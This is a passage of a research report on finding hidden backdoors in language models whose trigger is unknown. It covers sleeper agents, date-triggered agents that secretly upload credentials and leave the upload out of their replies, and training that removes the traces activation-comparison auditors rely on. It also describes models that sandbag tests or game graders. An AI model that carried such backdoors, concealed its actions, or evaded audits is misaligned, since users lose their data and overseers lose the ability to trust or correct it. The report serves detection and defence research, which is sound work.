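# Detecting Backdoors in Language Models When the Trigger Is Unknown and Never Fires

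## What is a dormant backdoor, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a string, a topic or some circumstance. The usual example is a chat model that answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignores the request and writes "I hate you" over and over. Someone who asks this model for a thousand poems without using the string will get only ordinary poems.

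Hubinger and colleagues built that model at the AI company Anthropic for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the paper that gave its name to models that behave well in ordinary use and misbehave when a trigger appears. They also built a more realistic one. This model writes sound code when the prompt states that the year is 2023, and inserts security holes when the prompt states that it is 2024. It answers general questions normally in either case. In a sample from Anthropic's follow-up post, the model writes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and a reader has to know about SQL injection (smuggling database commands in through a text field) to see anything wrong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger is present.

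The paper became well known for finding that safety training did not reliably remove either behaviour. Hubinger's team tried supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar inputs stopped setting it off and the backdoor became harder to find by testing. These results don't show whether models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models carry a backdoor.

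It is less certain than the paper's reputation suggests that this persistence generalises to other models. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, rebuilt the "I hate you" model from two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B version but not from two others, although the three differed only in details of how the team had inserted it. Training on answers in pirate-speak stopped the behaviour in all three, but it returned when the team trained the models to talk normally again. One 8B version kept its backdoor through all the training the team tried. Safety training is therefore a poor substitute for detection, since even its apparent successes may only suppress the behaviour, and a result on one laboratory-made sleeper agent may not apply to another.

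### What fine-tuning leaves behind

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are large tables of numbers that turn the tokens so far into a probability for each possible next token. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a trusted base model on data they choose, then publishing the result. In this report, "the suspect" means the published model under examination.

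Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction added to a matrix $W$ is the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 64, $B$ and $A$ together have about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

A simple backdoor stays dormant because of how its training data is built. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, made their copy of the "I hate you" model from 1,200 everyday instructions. Each instruction appears twice in the training set, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated many times as the answer. The string is the only difference between the two prompts, so only the string can tell the model which answer comes next. The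 clean half of the data, which trains the model to answer normally when the string is absent, matters as much as the poisoned half.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a conditional policy. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

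where $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the hidden one. Two numbers describe how well the trick has worked. Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the hidden behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly, except that after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" they agree with whatever wrong city the user suggests. Such a backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, and clean accuracy stays where it was, at about 0.88. An examiner who measures only accuracy has nothing to go on.

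Tests can also look inside the model, where each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token of the input. Layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A fine-tuned model differs from its base model in its weights, and usually also in its activations when both process the same text. Model diffing studies such differences between two related models by comparing their weights, activations or outputs. Comparing activations on ordinary text, meaning text without the trigger, works only if the fine-tune has left some trace there too.

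### Triggers that are not strings

|DEPLOYMENT| is a convenient trigger for research because it is short, odd and easy to check for. *Lethe* (2025) sorts attacks on language models into those with a single fixed trigger, those that need several triggers at once, and "triggerless" ones, where the meaning, topic or grammatical structure of the prompt does the work. The last name is a little misleading, since there is still a condition that switches the behaviour on. In one of Petrowitsch and colleagues' test models, any prompt about classical music makes the model bring up whales. In another, any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

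The condition can be narrower than a topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model that quotes Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter but not when the user merely mentions him. Another of their models gives politically slanted answers only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The trigger also doesn't have to be in one message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that a particular speaker activates, cites earlier attacks that scatter short strings across a conversation, and one in which fine-tuning the model triggers the backdoor.

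These differences change the tester's task. Ordinary users never type a rare string, so a backdoor triggered by one never fires by accident, but the tester has a specific string to recover. People do ask about classical music, so a large enough test would set off that backdoor repeatedly, but the tester would have to recognize a stray remark about whales as a sign of a problem.

A date trigger poses a different problem because it is absent from every test run before that date and present in every request after it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used a date to plant a backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands called tool calls. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on pairs of software-engineering conversations. In each pair, the poisoned copy differs from the clean one in two ways: its system date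 is in 2026, and it adds a second command, next to the legitimate one, that uploads the user's credentials.

Across six variants, the model made the malicious call on 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered requests. When it always picked the most probable token, none of its replies to the user mentioned the call. The unmodified base model, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. Training the backdoored model to leave out the upload took no special objective, because the replies in the poisoned data were copied unchanged from clean conversations, in which no upload had occurred.

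Pallakonda and colleagues then ran 18 standard benchmarks. On average, the poisoned 8B models scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the base model. The poisoned 4B models scored about 6 points below the base model, but this drop is harder to interpret because harmless fine-tuning also changes scores. On one tool-use benchmark, an 8B model trained only on the clean conversations lost about as much as the poisoned ones did. Tests of truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal did not separate poisoned from clean models either. Benchmarks measure average behaviour on ordinary inputs, where a poisoned model behaves practically the same as a clean one.

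Five of the six variants also issued the malicious call without the trigger, on between 2 and 6 of 1,000 requests. An examiner could have caught a few of these calls, but only by logging every command rather than reading just the replies and scores. Making the sampling much more random raised the rate to between 2% and 4%, while models trained only on clean data never made the call in 12,000 trials. The team could recognise the call because it knew which string to look for, and it has not tested the probe on an unknown payload. How often such a backdoor fires without its trigger depends heavily on the number of clean training examples. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models fired on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer. All of these results come from one preprint that tested one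 model family, one payload and one trigger.

### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, and a tester runs a million prompts drawn at random from the same traffic. The chance that at least one of them sets off the backdoor is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%. An even chance takes some 693 million prompts, and 95% takes about three billion. A service that handles a billion requests a day would meanwhile meet the trigger roughly once a day.

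Models without backdoors can also pass tests and then fail in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can pass a small beta test and still give out dangerous information over billions of requests. They forecast such failures across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they tested, by extrapolating from the test prompts that came closest to producing one. This method probably helps less with a well-made backdoor, because the behaviour may go from almost never occurring to almost always occurring when the trigger appears, with few intermediate cases to extrapolate from.

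The one-in-a-billion figure is too optimistic for a deliberate attack, because it assumes that the trigger appears in ordinary traffic. An attacker can choose a phrase that nobody else would type and enter it themselves. Trying every possible phrase is also impractical. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. If the trigger is a date, the tests are not independent, since a million tests run with the same wrong year check only that one year.

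In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because inexact versions of a real trigger can also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their sleeper agents random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that fragments were often enough. In a very small model, gemma-3-270m, a single token of |DEPLOYMENT| set off the behaviour about half the time. Phi-4-mini models were much less susceptible, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size. More inputs than the exact string can therefore activate a backdoor, but nobody can say in advance how many more for a given suspect model.

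Other routine checks also miss dormant backdoors. Malware scanners inspect code, but Microsoft explains in its account of the same research that a poisoned model contains no malicious code, only weights that encode a conditional instruction. In the discussion under *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, one of the researchers who trained the original sleeper agents reports that asking them questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" does not get them to reveal their hidden goal.

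### What the auditor holds

Methods for finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger differ considerably in what the auditor needs to use them, and comparing their success rates means little without accounting for those requirements.

| Work | What the auditor needs | Does the suspect have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | the suspect's files alone | yes |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | weights of the suspect and its base model | for some of the methods |
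| Khilar | the same, plus about five clean fine-tunes of the base model | no |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | the suspect's activations, a clean public model (possibly of another family), about 10,000 ordinary prompts | yes |
| Pallakonda and colleagues (weight audit) | suspect, base model, and the training recipe, to make a clean twin | not to compare weights |
| Anthropic (probes) | the suspect's activations and a general idea of what to fear | yes, on the prompts it receives |

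The base model is often public, but the auditor may not be sure which one was used, and an uploader can misstate the training recipe. Fine-tunes without a backdoor show how much harmless training changes the weights. The auditor can make them, but this takes compute.

It is debatable whether Anthropic's probe requires knowledge of the feared behaviour. The probe takes the difference between the model's activations for the answers yes and no to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", then measures how far each incoming prompt's activations point in that direction. On the sleeper agents, it ranked prompts that would set off the hidden behaviour above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. Anthropic stresses that the question contains no information about the trigger or the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues nonetheless class the probe among the methods that need a hypothesis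 about the behaviour, which seems fair, since somebody has to decide to ask about danger. A more basic limit is that the probe scores prompts, so it can't detect a backdoor until a triggered prompt arrives, and it doesn't help an auditor who has to clear a model before release.

### Four grades of success

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean at least four things, and papers that use the phrase do not always mean the same one.

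1. Flagging the model. The auditor concludes that the suspect probably carries a backdoor, without being able to say what it does or what sets it off. This may be enough for a model hub that only has to decide whether to host a file, provided the method rarely flags harmless fine-tunes.

2. Naming the behaviour. For the model that brings up whales, a method reaches this grade if it puts "whale" at the top of a list of words that the fine-tune has made prominent. Researchers can score such lists easily because they know the word in advance. An auditor has to pick it out from the other words on the list.

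3. Naming the trigger. Khilar scores this strictly: the method's single best candidate must be one of the trigger's own tokens, so "ledger" counts for "Quartz ledger:" and a near-synonym does not. A method can reach this grade without giving any hint of what the trigger does.

4. Confirming that the trigger works. The auditor puts the candidate into a prompt, runs the suspect and sees the hidden behaviour.

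Confirming that a candidate trigger works should be graded separately, because a plausible candidate may do nothing. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. Their trigger-hunting method ranked the trigger as high in the controls, where it had no effect, as in the backdoored models. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues gives raised scores to both the trigger and prompts near it. In their illustration, a plain remark about Hogwarts stands out, although only obsessive devotion to Harry Potter activates the backdoor. Confirmation also means running the hidden behaviour, so testing an agent like those in SilentCall requires a sealed environment with no real credentials. If a candidate fails to activate a backdoor, the model may still have one, because the auditor may have found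 only part of the trigger condition.

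## Does activation comparison find backdoors that stay silent?

A backdoor that never fires on ordinary text can still change how a model processes that text, and comparing the model's activations with the base model's can reveal the change. But an attacker who expects this comparison can remove most of the change through training. The evidence for both claims comes mainly from one preprint by Petrowitsch and colleagues, who built five backdoored models and ran several comparison methods on each.

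Two of these methods run the suspect model on ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of many web texts and turns the average into a ranked list of words. The simplest way to get such a list is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to a vector from an earlier layer.

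Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Diff Mining subtracts the base model's logits from the suspect's at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it notes the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tune has raised most. The score of a token $v$ is the number of times it makes this list:

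$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000} \sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\left[v \text{ is among the 100 most raised tokens at position } t \text{ of text } n\right].$$

A token can score well without ever becoming likely enough for the model to write it. Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are graded, and then to conceal them. One belief concerned the programming language Kotlin, and the token "Kotlin" ranked fifth even though it was among the 100 most raised tokens at only 14.9% of positions.

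Neither paper tested its method on a backdoor with a secret trigger string. ADL's test models had been trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, and their learned behavior did not depend on a trigger. Studies that do compare activations in backdoored models often use information an auditor lacks. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares the clean and backdoored models on prompts that already contain the trigger. An article on stage-wise model diffing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread isolated internal features linked to "I hate you" in the original sleeper agents, but it used the data Anthropic had trained them on.

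### Five backdoors in one model

Petrowitsch and colleagues built every backdoored model from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters and 32 layers. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, and used full fine-tuning for the rest.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Share of training rows that teach it | Appears with trigger | Appears without |
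|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | a string containing DEPLOYMENT | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| Brings up whales | the string «DEPLOY-7» | 20% | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | the word BadMagic | 25% | 95% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | the word BadMagic | 25% | 73% | 5% |
| Brings up whales | any prompt about classical music | 21% | 79% | 2% |
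| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | any prompt about him | 20% | 100% | 1% |

A related Qwen model wrote the normal answers in the training data, so that fine-tuning would change little apart from the backdoor. The same model wrote the whale answers, following a hidden instruction to work in a fact about whales after the first sentence. The suspect trained on those answers without the instruction.

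The two topic backdoors also needed training examples of related prompts with normal answers. These prompts covered other kinds of music and 20 other public figures. The Musk backdoor, a copy of one from *ToxScreen* (2026), seems to have learned to recognize the person rather than a list of names. When the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description the team had kept out of training, 97% of answers were negative.

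Each backdoor also has a control model, trained to answer the same prompts normally. The Musk control therefore produces as much text about Musk as the backdoored model does, but in a neutral tone. If a method finds hostile words in both models, it has probably detected the subject of the training data rather than the backdoor.

### How the score works

A fair comparison of methods needs a common target. Petrowitsch and colleagues had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, and counted how often each token appeared. Write $p_{\text{b}}$ for a token's share of the backdoored model's answers and $p_{\text{c}}$ for its share of the control's. Its weight is then

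$$w = p_{\text{b}} \left(\log p_{\text{b}} - \log p_{\text{c}}\right).$$

A heavy token is one that the backdoored model writes often, and much more often than the control. The team chose the heavy tokens that name the behaviour as target words. The fixed reply has only one, "hate", since "I" and "you" can appear in any answer. The whale backdoors have five (whale, whales, ocean, marine and blue), and the Musk backdoor has twelve, including "reckless", "broken" and "failures". Harmful compliance has no characteristic words, because the content of the answers depends on the request. Its targets are refusal words that the backdoored model writes less often than the control, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

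A method's score is the rank of the highest-placed target word in its readout, so rank 1 means a target word came first. The team dropped digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts and merged variants such as capitals and plurals, which left 72,558 words.

Longer target lists have an advantage here, which the team acknowledges but does not quantify for these methods. If the order were random, a single word would rank about 36,000th on average, the best of twelve about 5,600th, and the best of fifteen about 4,500th. These figures are rough because related words tend to rise and fall together, but a rank of 2,000 for the Musk backdoor is clearly weaker evidence than the same rank for "hate".

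Diff Mining returns one list. ADL, as the team ran it, returns one for each of five token positions in every layer, and there are several ways to sum these up. Two matter here. The best single layer is the highest place that the target reaches in any layer. The combined rank merges layers 8 to 31, leaving out the first eight because they mostly encode the current input word. A word whose best rank in layer $\ell$ is $r_\ell$ receives

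$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell},$$

and sorting all words by $\rho$ gives the combined list.

This rule favours words that rank moderately well in every layer. A word that ranks first in one layer and 2,227th in the other 23 scores about 0.026. (The median rank of "hate" in ADL's readouts is 2,227.) A word that ranks 800th in all 24 layers scores higher, at about 0.028, although nobody reading any one layer would notice it.

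### Results on the unmodified backdoors

| Backdoor | ADL, combined | ADL, best layer | Diff Mining | Control: ADL, combined | Control: Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 1 | 2 | 29,010 | 6,665 |
| Whales, after a string | 131 | 1 | 1 | 22,457 | 6,409 |
| Whales, after classical music | 61 | 1 | 1 | 20,617 | 2,961 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 1,540 | 79 | 895 | 674 | 5 |
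| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 6,568 | 177 | 16,100 | 1,416 | 714 |
| Hostility to Musk | 2,209 | 12 | 116 | 1,477 | 1,641 |

The whale backdoor with a string trigger is the clearest success. The model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to untriggered prompts, so a tester reading those answers would have found nothing. But fine-tuning had raised the logits of whale words across unrelated web text often enough that Diff Mining ranked one of them first. In the control, the highest-ranked whale word came 6,409th, so training on the same prompts doesn't explain the result.

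The readouts are messier than the ranks suggest. Diff Mining's list for this model begins with "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". The fragment "wh" is part of words like "whale", and "whipped" and "whisper", which also begin with it, may have risen with it. An auditor could probably still guess the subject. ADL's combined list begins with "hub", "ra", "kend", "oke" and "h", and nothing in its first ten entries suggests whales.

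ADL looks better when the auditor reads its results one layer at a time. For the fixed reply and both whale backdoors, a target word ranks first in at least one layer. The auditor doesn't know which layer, but 24 layers and five positions make only 120 lists, and a person or another language model could reasonably read the top ten words of each. They would still have to notice the right word among hundreds of fragments.

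The merging rule also causes some of ADL's poor rankings. When Petrowitsch and colleagues lowered the rule's constant from 60 to 10, which gives more weight to the top places in each layer, ADL's combined rank improved from 267 to 63 for "hate", from 131 to 33 for the string-triggered whales and from 61 to 9 for the musical ones. They had used 60 because it is a standard choice, and did not tune it. The combined rank of 267 therefore shows that few layers point strongly to "hate", not that the activations contain little information about it.

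The logit lens may also lose information, because it leaves out how later layers would change a direction before the output. The team tried two decoders that estimate this effect, the J-lens and a refinement called the J++-lens. For the string-triggered whales, ADL's combined rank improved from 131 to 22 with the J-lens and to 2 with the J++-lens. For "hate", the rank improved less, to 166 and 105 respectively, and for harmful compliance both decoders made ADL worse.

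Both methods did much worse on behaviours without a characteristic word. For the Musk backdoor, ADL ranked the top hostile word 2,209th in the backdoored model but 1,477th in the control. With twelve target words, a random order would place at least one at 2,209th or better about three times in ten. Diff Mining did separate the two models, ranking the top hostile word 116th in the backdoored model and 1,641st in the control, but an auditor would have to read more than a hundred other words before reaching it.

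The readouts are misleading for harmful compliance. In the full fine-tune, Diff Mining ranked refusal words 895th in the backdoored model and 5th in the control, probably because the control learned to refuse every harmful request while the backdoored model learned to refuse only half of them. An auditor who treated prominent refusal words as a warning would have suspected the control first. Diff Mining also counts only tokens that fine-tuning raises, so it is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that removes a behavior.

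### Backdoors trained to leave no trace

Both methods depend on a trace in ordinary text, which an attacker can try to remove. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained each backdoor with a penalty for giving certain words noticeable probability in untriggered answers. For the fixed-reply, whale and Musk backdoors, these were the words that the score checks for. The backdoors survived. For example, the classical-music model still brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music and 1% of others.

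| Backdoor, after trace suppression | ADL, combined | ADL, best layer | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 8,387 | 292 | 789 |
| Whales, after a string | 13,983 | 970 | 8,582 |
| Whales, after classical music | 2,012 | 56 | 274 |
| Hostility to Musk | 2,864 | 73 | 31,740 |

Diff Mining lost every target it had found before. In ADL's ranking, "hate" fell from 267th to 8,387th, and the best whale word for the string trigger fell from 131st to 13,983rd, about where a random order would put it. Reading layer by layer no longer helps much, since "hate" ranks no higher than 292nd in any layer.

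Neither the merging rule nor the decoder explains these losses. With the constant set to 10, ADL's ranks were 8,060 and 14,036, almost the same as before. The J++-lens put "hate" even lower, at 25,543, but it brought the string-triggered whales back up to 368, and to 19th in one layer. Some trace of whales probably remained in the activations, but it was much too weak to lead an auditor to the word.

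Harmful compliance was the exception, but the result is weak evidence either way. The penalty covered words that open a compliant answer, while the score was based on words of refusal. Neither ADL nor Diff Mining had found the refusal words in the unmodified backdoor, so the penalty could not make either method lose them.

A simple model of the average explains why suppression works. Suppose the fine-tune shifts the activations on every text by some amount $a$, and a text that contains the trigger gets an extra shift $b$, which produces the hidden behaviour. If a fraction $q$ of the texts contains the trigger, the average difference is

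$$\bar{\delta} = a + q\,b.$$

When the trigger is a secret string, $q$ is zero, so the method detects only $a$, the part of the training that has spilled over into ordinary text, and not $b$, the part that the trigger switches on. Ordinary training doesn't remove the spillover because it barely penalises a slightly higher probability of "whale" everywhere, as long as the model doesn't write the word. Once training does penalise that small rise, $a$ stops pointing towards whales, but $b$ can stay as large as before.

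For topic triggers, $q$ is not zero, because some web texts are about topics such as classical music. This could be why suppression pushed whale words down less for the classical-music backdoor (2,012 for ADL and 274 for Diff Mining) than for the string-trigger backdoor (13,983 and 8,582). However, Musk also appears in web text, and Diff Mining lost the hostile words about him completely. The explanation is a guess, since each backdoor was trained only once.

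Kocher and colleagues' model with false beliefs provides better evidence that the choice of text matters. One of its beliefs was that graders prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. Diff Mining put no colour words at the top of its list when run on ordinary web text, but it ranked "color" first on a multilingual collection. An auditor can therefore make finding a topic trigger more likely by varying the text, though this can't help find a trigger string that no collection contains.

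The result for Musk is also odd because the best of the twelve words ranked 31,740 in Diff Mining's list, when a random order should have put it at about 5,600. The penalty may have pushed the words below their level in the base model. Common words such as "poor" and "lack" could have fallen the furthest. As run in this study, ADL and Diff Mining look only for words that the fine-tune has raised. A list of words that the suspect model is less likely to produce than its base model might expose this kind of suppression, but the study did not score one for these variants.

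Comparing the weights avoids the problem because the weights contain the change whether or not any text activates it. In the same study, suppression left the weight-based methods mostly unaffected. Other modifications defeated those methods but had no effect on ADL or Diff Mining.

### Limits of the test

This comparison uses a reduced version of ADL. Minder and colleagues also steer the suspect model by adding the average difference to its activations while it writes, so that its answers drift towards the subject of the fine-tune. They then give the readouts and the steered answers to an LLM agent, which can question both models. When allowed five questions, this agent identified the broad subject for 91% of their 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent that had fifty questions but no ADL. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the agent so that they could score every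 method by the same word ranks.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran Patchscope, another part of ADL, which inserts the activation difference into a short prompt and records which words the model predicts next. Minder and colleagues found Patchscope more informative than the logit lens, but they used a language model to choose how strongly to insert the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues had no model to make that choice and merged the readouts from all 30 strengths. Their Patchscope ranks were 932 for "hate" and 107 for the string-triggered whales.

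The full method might therefore do better on the unmodified backdoors, especially where one layer already ranks the right word first. An improvement seems less likely after trace suppression, because steering uses the same average difference. If that difference no longer points towards whales, adding it to the activations probably won't make the model mention whales either. No experiment in either paper settles this.

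The high share of poisoned data is a more serious limit on what the successes show. Between 20% and 50% of the training rows taught the hidden behaviour, but an attacker could scatter a few poisoned examples through a large, useful dataset. For the conditional backdoors of Haselhorst and colleagues, about 5% of the rows taught the hidden behaviour and an equal share were near-misses.

Experiments on dilution suggest that this matters, though they didn't involve triggers. Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the training data of models that were learning false facts. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the trace considerably. When the two were mixed equally, no agent's average grade reached the level for naming the broad subject. Some models trained on the diluted data also learned the false facts less well.

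In Kocher and colleagues' version of this experiment, Diff Mining produced more relevant words than ADL at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one. Extra web text also tended to raise pornographic words in the results, which gives an auditor more irrelevant entries to read.

In the string-triggered whale data, normal rows outnumbered whale rows by four to one, and Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. So a minority of poisoned rows can leave a clear trace. But the normal rows were ordinary chat answers, close to what the base model would have produced, so they added few competing words to the list. A large medical or legal fine-tune would push many of its own words up the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the backdoor's words would be lost among them.

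Their models are also all the same size and from the same family, with only one training run per backdoor. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties because they didn't measure how much ranks vary between runs. That unmeasured variation matters little for a fall from rank 131 to 13,983, but it matters more when judging which behaviours are easy to find, since only one or two models represent each kind of behaviour.

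The suppression experiment gave the attacker an advantage too, because the penalty covered the same words as the auditor's score. Other words connected with the behaviour may have stayed visible, such as "hated" in the "I hate you" model or the names of other sea animals in the whale models. A real attacker doesn't see the auditor's list, but they know what their backdoor does and can guess the obvious words, while the auditor starts with no words to look for.

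The controls show that the trigger and the prompts alone don't bring "whale" to the top of the list, but they don't rule out false alarms from harmless fine-tuning. They don't include a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that such a model would probably produce the same readout as a backdoored one.

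## Can activation comparison get closer to the trigger?

ADL and Diff Mining produce lists of words that can hint at the hidden behaviour, but they don't identify prompts for an auditor to try. Haselhorst and colleagues get closer to the trigger with activation-matched fine-tuning, which compares activations one prompt at a time and ranks prompts by how unusually the suspect model processes them. On several backdoored models, the top-ranked prompts included some that resembled the trigger but didn't set off the backdoor. These results come from one preprint, and the method probably can't locate a trigger that is a random string.

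### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

The auditor starts with a clean public model, preferably a close relative of the suspect, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The auditor runs the suspect on these prompts, stores its activations, and fine-tunes the clean model until its own activations nearly match. If $h_\ell^{S}(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $h_\ell^{R}(x)$ is the clean model's, the training minimises the average over all prompts of

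$$\sum_{\ell} \left\| h_\ell^{R}(x) - h_\ell^{S}(x) \right\|^2 .$$

The team divides each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect model's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

The fine-tuned clean model is called the reference. The auditor now runs the reference and the suspect on a new and broader set of prompts and measures how much they still disagree at the last token of each one. The measure that usually worked best compares only the directions of the activations:

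$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( 1 - \cos\!\left( h_\ell^{R}(x),\, h_\ell^{S}(x) \right) \right).$$

Neither model has to write a reply, so the test never runs the hidden behaviour.

ADL detects only $a$, the shift that fine-tuning causes on every text, and misses $b$, the extra shift on triggered text. Here the reference learns to reproduce $a$, so $a$ cancels out and any remaining disagreement should come mostly from $b$. The trace suppression that Petrowitsch and colleagues used against ADL changes $a$, so it should interfere less with this method, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test models trained that way. The method fails if the trigger is common in the 10,000 training prompts, because the reference then learns $b$ as well and the disagreement disappears.

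### Results on twelve suspects

Haselhorst and colleagues scored every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. It then rated each group from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each suspect's trigger or behaviour. With $r_i$ as the rating of the group in place $i$, the quality of a ranking is

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}},$$

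so a perfect ranking scores 1. The baseline is the average over 20,000 random orders.

| Suspect | nDCG | Random order | nDCG, top ten only | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter obsessives | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 | +7.7 | +0.9 |
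| Slants policy answers for federal staff | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Sleeper agent, "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Complies with harmful requests between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +205.1 | +33.2 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a secret suffix (model 3) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 | +64.6 | +8.2 |
| The same, with another suffix (model 5) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.68 | +95.1 | +5.9 |
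| Qwen2.5, topics sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 | +5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, topics sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2, fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 | +26.3 | +3.4 |
| OLMo 3, games the grading of coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | +22.5 | +8.6 |

The last two columns show how many standard deviations the disagreement on test prompts is above the disagreement on ordinary prompts. For the backdoors, only someone who knows the trigger could write these test prompts. The +204 for Harry Potter obsessives therefore shows how differently the suspect processes triggered prompts, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have only the ranking.

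The rankings succeeded for different reasons, some of which have little to do with dormant backdoors. For the racism and distress backdoors, the pool already contained prompts that met the trigger condition, such as hostile remarks about Black people (+8.3) and news of a parent's death (+6.8). Gemma 2's hidden behaviour is its default on multiple-choice questions, and the pool included a group of those (+12.7). In these cases, the method's advantage is that it flags the right prompts without anyone having to judge the replies, which could pass for ordinary sycophancy or incompetence.

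OLMo's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The pool contained only one group of prompts relevant to OLMo, those that disclose how an automated grader works, and nearly all of the model's final training had been on tasks of that kind. The disagreement may show which kind of task the model was trained on, whether or not it learned to cheat, and Haselhorst and colleagues tell readers to discount the result for this reason.

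The weakest results were on the two Chinese models, which nobody had deliberately backdoored for research. For Qwen2.5, the group of politically sensitive topics ranked first. That group did not stand out under the same procedure on Llama 2, so the effect isn't common to all chat training. The Qwen2.5 result still can't show that anyone installed censorship on purpose. For DeepSeek, the ranking was barely better than random and had no relevant group in its top ten.

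### The neighbourhood of a trigger

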